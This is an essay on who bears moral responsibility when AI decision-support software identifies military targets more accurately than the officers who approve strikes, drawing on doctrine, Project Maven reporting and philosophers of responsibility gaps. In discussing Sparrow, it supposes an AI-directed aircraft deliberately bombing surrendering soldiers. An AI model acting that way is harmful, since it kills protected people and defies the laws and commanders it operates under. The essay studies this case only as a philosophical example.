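# Human moral responsibility for lethal force when the machine is the better analyst

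## What the question is, and what it takes to be responsible for a killing

Armed forces now use AI to find, identify and rank targets, and on some of these tasks the software is faster and more accurate than the people who use it. People and AI systems that share such a task form a human-machine team. Governments that field these teams hold that a human stays responsible for any resulting death because a human approves the strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The ICRC, the Red Cross body that watches over the laws of war, likewise holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for the use of force.

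Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the machine is unreliable, the approving officer knows to check its output. The case is harder when the machine is usually right where she would have been wrong, because she then has good reason to accept whatever it produces. It becomes unclear what her approval adds, or what she is to blame for if the missile kills a family.

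### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

The US *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Suppose the target is a rocket launcher on a truck that has just driven out of a garage.

In the find step, a sensor picks up the truck. Commanders decide beforehand what the sensors should look for and where, but software can do much of the looking. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support software, applies computer vision to satellite and other imagery and highlights objects for an analyst to review. The fix step then establishes what the object is and where it is, precisely enough to shoot at it. Software can combine the data and propose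 an identification, which a person accepts or rejects. The Air Force regards this identification as crucial to having a valid target, so an error here carries into every later step. In the track step, sensors follow the truck as it moves, and if they lose it the staff may have to start again.

In the target step, staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a weapon and seek permission to attack. They send the request up the chain of command through Maven. The Air Force wants the command post with the best picture of the situation to have the authority to approve it, so a commander may delegate that authority downwards. For certain sensitive targets, approval must come from above the commander of the whole joint force. In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the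 order to a crew, who fire. Analysts then use new sensor data from the scene to assess whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. Strikes scheduled in advance go through essentially the same steps, but over three or four days instead of minutes.

A person need not do very much in this sequence. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers looked and agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The 18th Airborne Corps, which ran the exercise, later matched the performance of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. According to Probasco, army leaders hope that firing units will make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a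 target. If a cell of 20 shared that load equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, put Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson worries that commanders, who still make the final call, are becoming less able to cross-check it.

The approver's decision also depends on choices she did not make. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that software that ranks targets affects which ones people see and dwell on. If the software fails to mark an ambulance on her map, she cannot ask about it, even though she can reject a target marked as a launcher that looks to her like a milk lorry.

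### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People specify in advance, in general terms, the type of target, the area and the period of time, and the weapon applies that description to whatever its sensors detect. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system gathers information and recommends targets or actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun see the practical difference in how each can cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills nobody unless a person believes it and acts on it.

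A second set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), a study of how autonomous weapons may affect the conscience of their users, sets out the three usual roles. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can interrupt attacks that otherwise go ahead, and a person out of the loop does neither once the system is active. Decision support keeps a person in the loop by definition, while an autonomous weapon leaves people on or out of the loop.

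Diplomats and lawyers have mostly worried about autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that decision support has had comparatively little attention. But Blanchard and Bruun argue that the same equipment can be either, depending on its settings and the orders that govern it. Their example is the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages it alone.

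Imagine two Patriot operators. One switches to automatic and watches. The other stays in manual and presses the button for every track the computer marks as hostile. The same missiles fly at the same aircraft in both cases. Both operators could have stopped a launch, so they differ only if the second is ready to refuse in some cases, for reasons of her own. If she is not, she is what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver", and differs little from someone who is absent. It is hard to tell from outside whether she is one, because an operator who studied every track and found the computer right each time would leave an identical log.

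So the question of responsibility arises for both kinds of system, and several organisations now treat it that way. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision support can degrade the judgment it is meant to aid. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes 2026), written for the campaign group Article 36, goes further and calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules exist.

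### Why armed forces want these teams

Armies have serious reasons to use software in targeting. Sensors now produce more data than any staff can read. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, add that armies need large numbers of cheap machines because modern battlefields destroy equipment so fast, and that they want to act faster, spare their own soldiers, and have systems that keep working when the enemy jams communications. Large human staffs have also made deadly targeting errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. If software would have caught such errors, refusing to use it also gets people killed.

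One reason to keep people involved is ethical pressure against leaving killing to machines. Another is that AI systems still fail in surprising ways, especially when an enemy is trying to fool them. A third comes from Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* that a mixed team can outperform either people or machines alone, because people generally do better at tasks that depend on context, and machines at tasks that demand volume, precision, speed or consistent repetition.

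The popular image for humans and machines working together is the centaur, the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body. Alexander recounts that the military analyst Paul Scharre used it in the book *Army of None* for a pairing that would combine the precision and reliability of automation with the flexibility of human intelligence. In this picture, a human uses judgment to direct a machine that carries out the decisions precisely.

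The word "team" is disputed. Rickli and colleagues think a real team needs shared understanding and two-way communication, and they place Maven's object-recognition software somewhere between a tool and a collaborator. More importantly, they argue that people who trust a system too little underuse it, while those who trust it too much use it where it is unsuitable and give up control.

The centaur picture assumes that the human half has something to add. That was easy to believe of earlier weapons. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that a guided missile carried out a decision a person had already made, whereas AI makes the decision itself. This overstates AI's procedural role in decision support, where a person must still act on the output, but it fairly describes what happens when the person never disagrees.

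However, a machine is only ever the better analyst on particular questions. Software may be correct more often than a person about whether a truck is a rocket launcher, yet be no help in deciding whether to destroy it. In British targeting, Summers writes, a legal adviser considers whether forces could strike a target within international law, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a local population against the force that needs its help. People might therefore still decide whether to strike even when the machine is better at identifying targets, provided that someone has time to consider the question.

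### What "responsible" can mean

Arguments about who is responsible for a machine's mistake often go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a sea captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety, got drunk every night, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" means that he had a duty, and the second means that he caused the loss. *Hart on Responsibility* lists four senses that Hart distinguished: role, cause, liability and capacity. A slightly different list of five is more useful for military AI.

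- **Causal responsibility** is having brought something about. A gust of wind that carries a bomb into a school is causally responsible for the deaths, and nobody blames the wind.
- **Moral responsibility** is being a fitting target of praise or blame. An officer who approves a strike on a bus that she knows to be full of refugees deserves blame, whether or not any court ever hears of it.
- **Accountability** is being obliged to answer to someone for what happened and to bear consequences. A commander may have to explain a bad strike to an inquiry, and lose the command over it, after having acted reasonably throughout.
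- **Legal liability** is exposure to punishment or to a duty to pay compensation. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defective fuse although none of its staff was careless.
- **The duties of a role** are what a job requires of its holder before anything goes wrong. An intelligence officer may have the duty to keep the no-strike list up to date.

Someone can be accountable for a killing without deserving blame for it, and vice versa. A government can make an officer accountable by writing a regulation, but the regulation cannot make her deserve blame. When officials say that a human "remains responsible", they may mean only that some named person will have to answer for the killing.

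### Control and knowledge

Moral responsibility is the sense of responsibility most at risk from a better machine, because it depends on facts about the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the usual view, that a person is morally responsible for an act if and only if she meets two conditions. The control condition requires that she had enough control over what she did. The knowledge condition requires that her state of mind was such that others can properly hold her to account for the act and its consequences. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces both conditions back at least to Aristotle.

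The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one standard notion of control, which is that the person could have done otherwise. A man lacks control if someone else forces his finger down on a trigger. A nurse who injects poison from a vial that the factory mislabelled has control but lacks knowledge. However, ignorance is not always an excuse. If the label was correct and the nurse never read it, most people would blame her for not looking.

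In principle the approving officer meets both conditions, since she can refuse and she knows that her approval will kill. But she may meet each only weakly in practice. She may have about a minute to refuse and no time to inspect the data behind the identification, and much of what she knows about the truck comes from software. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether she is more like the nurse with the mislabelled vial or the nurse who did not look. If no one meets both conditions, the death falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

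Accurate software makes the officer's position harder. Suppose that it identifies rocket launchers correctly 95 times in 100, that she alone manages 85, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 vehicles they will disagree about 185 times, and the software will be right in about 142 of those cases and the officer in about 43. Unless she can recognise the 43, she will make the fewest mistakes by accepting the software's answer every time. The better the software, the stronger her moral reason to accept its answer, since mistakes mean dead civilians or missed launchers. But as she accepts it more consistently, her own judgment contributes less, until the same trucks would be destroyed without her. A conscientious officer therefore has reason to give approval without exercising her own judgment, and governments point to that approval when they say that a human is responsible.

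## Philosophical argument: does anyone remain to blame?

The philosophical debate about responsibility gaps began with learning machines, most of them civilian. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do. Matthias uses "control" broadly, to include the knowledge that responsibility requires.

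The operating manual for an ordinary device determines who has control. It specifies how the device will behave, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally explode.

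A manual cannot specify what a machine will learn after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to steer. It then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and wrote it correctly, and the rover gathered the records that caused the error after it landed.

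The technical part of the argument is that programmers gradually lose control over their machines. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so its makers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If it keeps learning by trial and error while in use, it has to make some errors to improve, and the programmer has to allow them. Society must then either do without such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

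Much of this argument depends on the machine learning during use. An army can train a system, stop it from learning, and test the exact version it will field. Matthias answers that test statistics don't help, because they cannot guarantee that the machine will not err on a given occasion. But this is a stricter standard than people apply to each other. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in fifty has no guarantee either, and is still responsible for the decision to operate.

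Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has an "informational advantage" over them, whether or not the machine learns. One example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where there is no senior pathologist. Matthias rejects the idea that an expert should check each diagnosis, because if experts were available nobody would need the software. Armed forces do have experts, and want the software anyway because it is faster. But an officer who has less information about a truck than the software has is not much better able to check the result than a village nurse is to check the diagnosis.

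### Whom to try for a robot's war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the machine does it.

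The question matters because, in Sparrow's view, a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. The rule that soldiers must spare civilians must also apply to someone. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

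Sparrow then considers who might be to blame, starting with the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. And if the system is really autonomous, it can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

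The comparison between programmers and parents is weaker than it looks. Parents stop being responsible for their grown children because the children become responsible for themselves, but as Sparrow goes on to insist, a machine that leaves the factory takes on no such responsibility. A more natural comparison is with someone who releases a dangerous animal. Still, if the programmers gave an honest warning, most of the blame seems to pass to whoever ignored it.

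Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for existing weapons but not for ones that choose their own targets. He argues that the officer's orders influence what such a machine does but don't determine it, so the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to punish her for its choices.

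This is the most doubtful step. Suppose an officer can hit a bridge with either a shell that has a 1% chance of drifting into a school or a robot that has a 1% chance of selecting the school. She knows the same thing and takes the same risk in both cases. Sparrow thinks the robot's choice makes a difference, but admits that the sense in which the robot "could" choose otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious".

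Sparrow tries to explain the difference by comparing the robots to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commander does not control but are too young to be blamed for them. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will likewise be too independent for their commander to be responsible for what they do, but not independent enough to be responsible themselves. However, if a warlord armed children and they killed villagers, most people would blame him for the deaths, and would blame him more because the children cannot be held responsible.

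The last candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to blame only what one could punish, and that punishment has to make its object suffer. An army could destroy the robot or restrict its movements, but grieving relatives would not see that as justice. If a robot could suffer in a way that moved people to pity, it would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be no point in sending it in a soldier's place. Cogley challenges this step in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, and the link between blame and suffering is debatable, since people blame criminals who are indifferent to prison. But on either view, no existing targeting system could plausibly be blamed.

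Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims, because nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or to an officer who is blamed for something she did not control.

Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval avoids this problem in the short to medium term, but expects the pace of combat to push people out of the decision. Sparrow adds that a version of the problem arises even if people still make the final decision. A fighter pilot, for example, may rely on a computer that turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. Sparrow leaves open whether the pilot is responsible for shooting down an ally when an icon is wrong, although this case is much closer to the work of today's targeting cells than the murderous robot is.

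### Taking a known risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defends the view that the commander is responsible. In Himmelreich's example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and the drone wrongly identifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate. Everything depends on what it means to control an outcome. Himmelreich proposes that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

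- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this test, the commander does not control the bombing of this particular column, because if she had given the same order on a slightly different morning, the drone might have bombed nobody. But she does control whether the region contains an armed drone that may attack the wrong people, since that risk exists only if she gives the order. Himmelreich argues that this is enough control to help make her responsible.

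If the commander controls only the risk, it seems she can be blamed only for taking it. If the risk was reasonable, she did nothing wrong, even though the people in the column died. Himmelreich can accept this, because on his account responsibility need not involve blame. It may mean owing people an explanation and perhaps an apology. That would give the relatives some of what Sparrow thinks they deserve, but a court would still have no one to convict.

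Himmelreich also limits the argument to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon, and sets aside the knowledge condition for responsibility. The officer who approves strikes has more control than the drone's commander, since she can refuse this strike on this truck. But she lacks knowledge, a problem his argument does not address.

### Sharing the responsibility

Sparrow looks for a single culprit, but Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues that responsibility for a strike usually belongs to several people jointly. People act jointly when each does a part, believing that together they will achieve a shared end, and each has that end only because the others do.

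In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man digging, apparently to bury a bomb. Analysts judge from a drone's close-up pictures that he is burying one. The commander gives the order and the drone's operator fires. Miller holds each of them responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The operator cannot escape responsibility by saying that the analysts identified the man, nor can the analysts by saying that they did not fire. Miller would also assign some responsibility to designers, manufacturers and politicians who knew a weapon was unpredictable and let it go into use.

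Miller does not count software that does the analysts' work as a member of the group. The software can cause a death, but it cannot recognise or act on moral reasons, so the responsibility stays with the people. For weapons with a person in the loop, Miller therefore requires a human analyst to verify each target the software proposes, for instance by studying more pictures, and warns analysts against relying on the software too much. Under restrictive conditions, Miller also accepts some weapons with a person only on the loop, where the software selects the targets itself and people can override it. One example is defence against an air attack too large for people to handle.

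Verification works as long as the analyst can tell good proposals from bad ones. In the all-human crew, the operator can reasonably trust the analysts because they are answerable for their judgment. If software makes the judgment, nobody is answerable for it unless a person redoes the analysis. If that person is a worse analyst than the software, redoing the analysis will either introduce new errors or become a formality.

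Blame is also hard to assign in large groups, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies produced harms for which nobody was to blame long before AI did. Each person contributes a little and has a legitimate excuse. Holding people jointly responsible prevents them from hiding behind one another, but it is hard to see how it makes anyone blameworthy if all the excuses are legitimate.

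### Denying the gap, or filling it by appointment

Some philosophers think there was never a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Daniel Tigard's argument for this view. If a human is responsible for what the machine did, there is no gap. If no human is, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then nobody deserved the blame and people were wrong to demand it.

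A drone strike that leaves nobody to blame still differs from a landslide. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap captures the difference by requiring that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. An army that replaces a soldier with software removes somebody who could have answered for the killing, and the victims can reasonably complain about that decision. Himmelreich nevertheless doubts that gaps are bad in themselves, partly because the definition also covers harm done by animals, which few people regard as a moral scandal.

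Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller admit that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they must be a problem. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of their view, society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when nobody was careless, and it can accept the same of AI if the technology reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturers, programmers and users together. It also matters that people who live under a drone usually do not benefit from it as people who cross a bridge do.

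A more practical reply is to appoint someone to answer for what the machine does, rather than look for the person who deserves blame. An army could choose whoever is best able to prevent mistakes and can fairly be asked to take responsibility for them. Miller argues that institutions can close responsibility gaps by redesigning roles, because a new role gives its holder moral as well as legal duties that nobody had before. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a bargain in which a person gets the prestige of a high office and agrees in advance to answer for the machine's actions. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard also defend accepting responsibility voluntarily.

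Appointing someone creates accountability, and it can also create grounds for blame. If an officer accepts the duty of keeping the no-strike list up to date and neglects it, she deserves blame for what follows. But if she keeps the list perfectly and the missile kills a family anyway, she is not guilty, even though her agreement may oblige her to explain the strike, resign or face a penalty. Punishing her as though she were guilty would be unfair in just the way Sparrow feared. A junior officer may also not have been free to refuse the duty.

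### Are some gaps welcome?

People may want someone to punish whether or not anyone deserves it. In 2016 Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where a machine does harm and people want revenge on a wrongdoer, but no one is culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's concern that this could feed the desire for a scapegoat. In a targeting cell, the officer whose name is on the approval would be an obvious scapegoat.

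Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps may be a good thing. He starts from tragic choices, in which moral demands conflict and any decision leaves something wrong behind. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it has to leave one without it. People can pretend that the choice was not tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Danaher thinks that each strategy has drawbacks, but that handing the choice to a machine can have smaller ones than handing it to a person, because it spares people some of the psychological and moral burden. This benefit exists only if nobody later insists that a human bear that burden. Danaher stresses that his argument applies only to some choices.

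It is not clear that targeting is one of them. Whether a truck is a rocket launcher is a question of fact, and an officer who gets it wrong has made a mistake, not a tragic choice. Whether to destroy a launcher parked beside a block of flats may well be a tragic choice, but software is not obviously better at making it, and there are good reasons to want it to weigh on whoever decides. Handing that choice to software would relieve the people who do the killing and leave the families in the flats with nobody to answer to them.

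### Four gaps, and which of them an approver could close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists for treating one kind of responsibility gap as the whole problem and as insoluble. Their own paper distinguishes four kinds, and a human approver would help with some more than others.

**Culpability** is blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. AI opens a gap in culpability because it makes outcomes harder to predict and prevent, which gives everyone involved a better excuse. The person who approves a strike fills that gap only when her excuse is bad. If she could see an ambulance on the screen and approved the strike anyway, she is to blame. If the picture, the map and the software all showed a launcher, she is not to blame, even though her approval is on record.

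**Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because the software behind it is opaque. Someone who approves a strike can meet this duty if she has her own reasons, such as having seen launch rails on the back of a truck. If she can say only that the software marked the truck, she has explained why she approved the strike but not why the truck was a target.

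**Public accountability** is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a public forum, such as a parliament. AI shifts discretion from them to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies whose work is hard to scrutinise. An approver can appear before an inquiry, but she probably cannot explain why a contractor chose a particular confidence threshold, so she cannot give a full account alone.

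**Active responsibility** is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote society's shared goals. A gap opens when people do not know they have this duty, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine soldiers with a new AI weapon who know the law but break it because they are poorly trained or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. An approver could do the most good in this gap, since she can still stop the strike, but she would need training, time, and superiors who do not punish her for refusing.

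### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments hope to prevent gaps by requiring meaningful human control over weapons. Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase, but for several years nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant, until Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered one in 2018. Their theory has two conditions, and Wood (2026) quotes and criticises both in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*.

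The first condition, tracking, is that a system should respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank. If the tank's crew climbs out and surrenders, the reason for attacking is gone, and a system that tracks reasons would hold its fire. The second condition, tracing, is that the system's actions should trace back to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one person involved. That person need not be the one who presses the button, and an operator who presses it without knowing what the system can and cannot tell apart does not satisfy the condition.

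Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to everything morally relevant around them. Decision-support software raises the opposite worry. If it identifies vehicles better than people do, it may track the relevant facts very well while the people around it understand less and less about why a given vehicle is on the target list.

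Wood thinks the tracking condition demands too much. Suppose you set your office thermostat, forgetting that a colleague is coming whose medical condition will make him ill if the room is cold. The thermostat does not respond to your colleague's needs, but you control it, and if he falls ill the fault is yours. International law also places its demands on the people who use weapons, and does not require the weapons themselves to respond to moral reasons.

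According to Wood, those people can have all the control they need before launch. For example, an autonomous anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration might be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. They can limit its range, make it switch itself off after an hour, or add a camera and require every sensor to agree before it fires. If a commander then sends it to destroy all the armoured vehicles in one map square and it hits a bulldozer, she is like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from. She controlled the weapon and knew the risk, though she did not control the result. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and requires users to be competent enough to foresee what their weapon will do.

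The argument is persuasive about tanks in open country, because a tank has a distinctive weight, noise and shape that sensors can measure. But Miller observes that machines can only follow measurable stand-ins for moral categories, and no combination of weight and noise stands in for "has surrendered". The thermostat's owner can also foresee almost everything that might matter in an office, while a commander can foresee much less of what will happen in a town over the next six hours. Wood accepts that precautions must grow as the time and distance between launch and impact increase.

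Wood then turns to decision support, distinguishing *will-extending* systems, which help a person do what she has already decided to do, from *will-offloading* systems, whose recommendations take the place of her own decision. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and limits, because there will be no chance to do so later. Someone who uses decision support gets the machine's answer first, and it influences everything she thinks afterwards. If she comes to trust it more than herself and defers to it, Wood says, she is no longer acting as a moral agent, even though no strike goes ahead without her. Wood calls such people "meat-robots pressing buttons". On this view, a weapon with nobody in the loop can be under better human control than a system in which a person approves every attack, which is awkward for governments that rely on human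 approval.

The distinction is between ways of using a system. Wood grants that, with good design and training, decision support can aid judgment. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to a map square because software recommended it has offloaded her will as much as anyone who approves a machine's recommendation.

### Machines that are usually right

Most of the machines in this debate go wrong in ways nobody wanted or expected. Matthias's rover drives into a hole, Sparrow's aircraft massacres prisoners, and Himmelreich's drone attacks surrendering men. If a weapon did such things often, whoever kept using it would be reckless and could easily be blamed.

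Blame is harder to assign when the machine is better than the people it helps. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, the software misidentifies 50 and the officer on her own would misidentify 150. A commander who adopts the software takes a known risk, but a smaller one than she would take without it. She may also have set sensible limits and trained her staff well. The software still makes 50 mistakes, and any resulting deaths come from a decision she was right to make. The difficulty has little to do with unpredictability, since she may have known the error rate almost exactly.

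Matthias's remark about informational advantage and Sparrow's fighter pilot come close to this case, but neither author considers whether the person ought to trust the machine. Wood discusses deference and treats it mainly as a surrender of the will. Yet an officer who wants to minimize civilian deaths might decide to defer after careful thought, and it is not obvious that she has surrendered her will.

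## Philosophical argument: what a better machine does to the person who approves

An officer adds no judgment of her own if she accepts every recommendation from software that is more accurate than she is. If she instead studies each case and acts on her own view, she will correct some of the software's mistakes, but she may replace more of its right answers with wrong ones. Her government wants her independent judgment, so that somebody is responsible, and it also wants the software's accuracy, but she may not be able to provide both.

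Deference means adopting the machine's answer because the machine gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. There is a respectable philosophical case for deference, even though it sounds like a failure of duty.

### The case for deferring

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate for you if you would act on the reasons that apply to you more reliably by following its instructions than by working things out yourself. On his account, the instruction should then replace your own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator have not accepted arbitration if each then weighs the ruling against their own view of who was right.

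Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out several of her conditions. An authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason "replaces my other reasons". The reason does not depend on what the belief is, so if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. I am justified in believing the authority if I conscientiously judge that beliefs I take from it are more likely to survive my later reflection.

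Zagzebski was writing about people, but the justification rests largely on reliability, which software can also have. An officer who has seen good test results can conscientiously judge that she will make fewer mistakes if she accepts the software's identifications. She has then already used her judgment in deciding to trust the software, and it would be unreasonable to reconsider that decision for every truck.

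Other philosophers think that replacing all of one's own reasons with an authority's goes too far. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that doing so gives bad results, especially when the person and the authority already agree. An officer who had seen launch rails on a truck would have to set that observation aside once the software's assessment matched hers, and could no longer cite it if an inquiry asked why she approved the strike. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that one should neither always replace one's reasons with the authority's nor always add the two together.

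Raz's account also limits deference, because an authority's word replaces only the reasons that the authority was supposed to consider. If a liaison officer has just phoned to say that an aid convoy is in the street, and the software has no access to the call, its answer cannot replace that reason. Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. A sum of thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing unless they add the numbers again. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong. A person can therefore accept an authority's answers in general and still reject clear mistakes without redoing the work.

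The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote his point that designers can build robots without emotions that "cloud their judgment". They oppose autonomous weapons but acknowledge that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that a state is obliged to use an autonomous weapon even if it obeys the laws of war only as well as the average human-operated drone does, because it spares soldiers physical danger and psychological harm.

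Arkin's claim is about what engineers could build, and it is strongest for soldiers who are frightened or angry. An officer in a targeting cell is more likely to be tired than enraged. For her, the most important question is whether she makes the software's answers better or worse.

### When a second opinion helps

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. Let *a* be the share of the machine's answers that are right, *h* the share of its errors that the officer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she overturns. The team is right when the machine is right and she leaves its answer alone, or when the machine is wrong and she corrects it:

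team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than *a*, the accuracy of the machine alone, only if

h/f > a/(1 − a)

If the machine is right 95% of the time, it gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. So the officer improves the results only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

Suppose she catches 40% of the errors and overturns 5% of the right answers. Over 1,000 vehicles she corrects 20 of the machine's 50 errors but spoils about 48 of its 950 right answers, and accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.9225. If she overturns only 1% of the right answers, she spoils about 10 of them, and accuracy rises to 0.9605. The better the machine, the fewer right answers she can afford to overturn:

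| Machine's accuracy | Ratio h/f needed | Right answers she can overturn, per 1,000, if she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 100 |
| 90% | 9 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 21 |
| 99% | 99 | 4 |

Suppose the officer reviews the machine's work by redoing the analysis and going with her own answer. If she is right 85% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, she will correct 85% of its errors but overturn 15% of its right answers, and the team will be exactly as accurate as she is alone. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, she should act on a sign of error only if it is more than 19 times as common among the machine's wrong answers as among its right ones. Her own disagreement is less than 6 times as common. She can still help without being the better analyst if she intervenes rarely and on good evidence. A vague feeling that the truck looks like a milk lorry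 probably fails this test. A large red cross on its roof may well pass, and missing one is the kind of clear mistake Raz had in mind.

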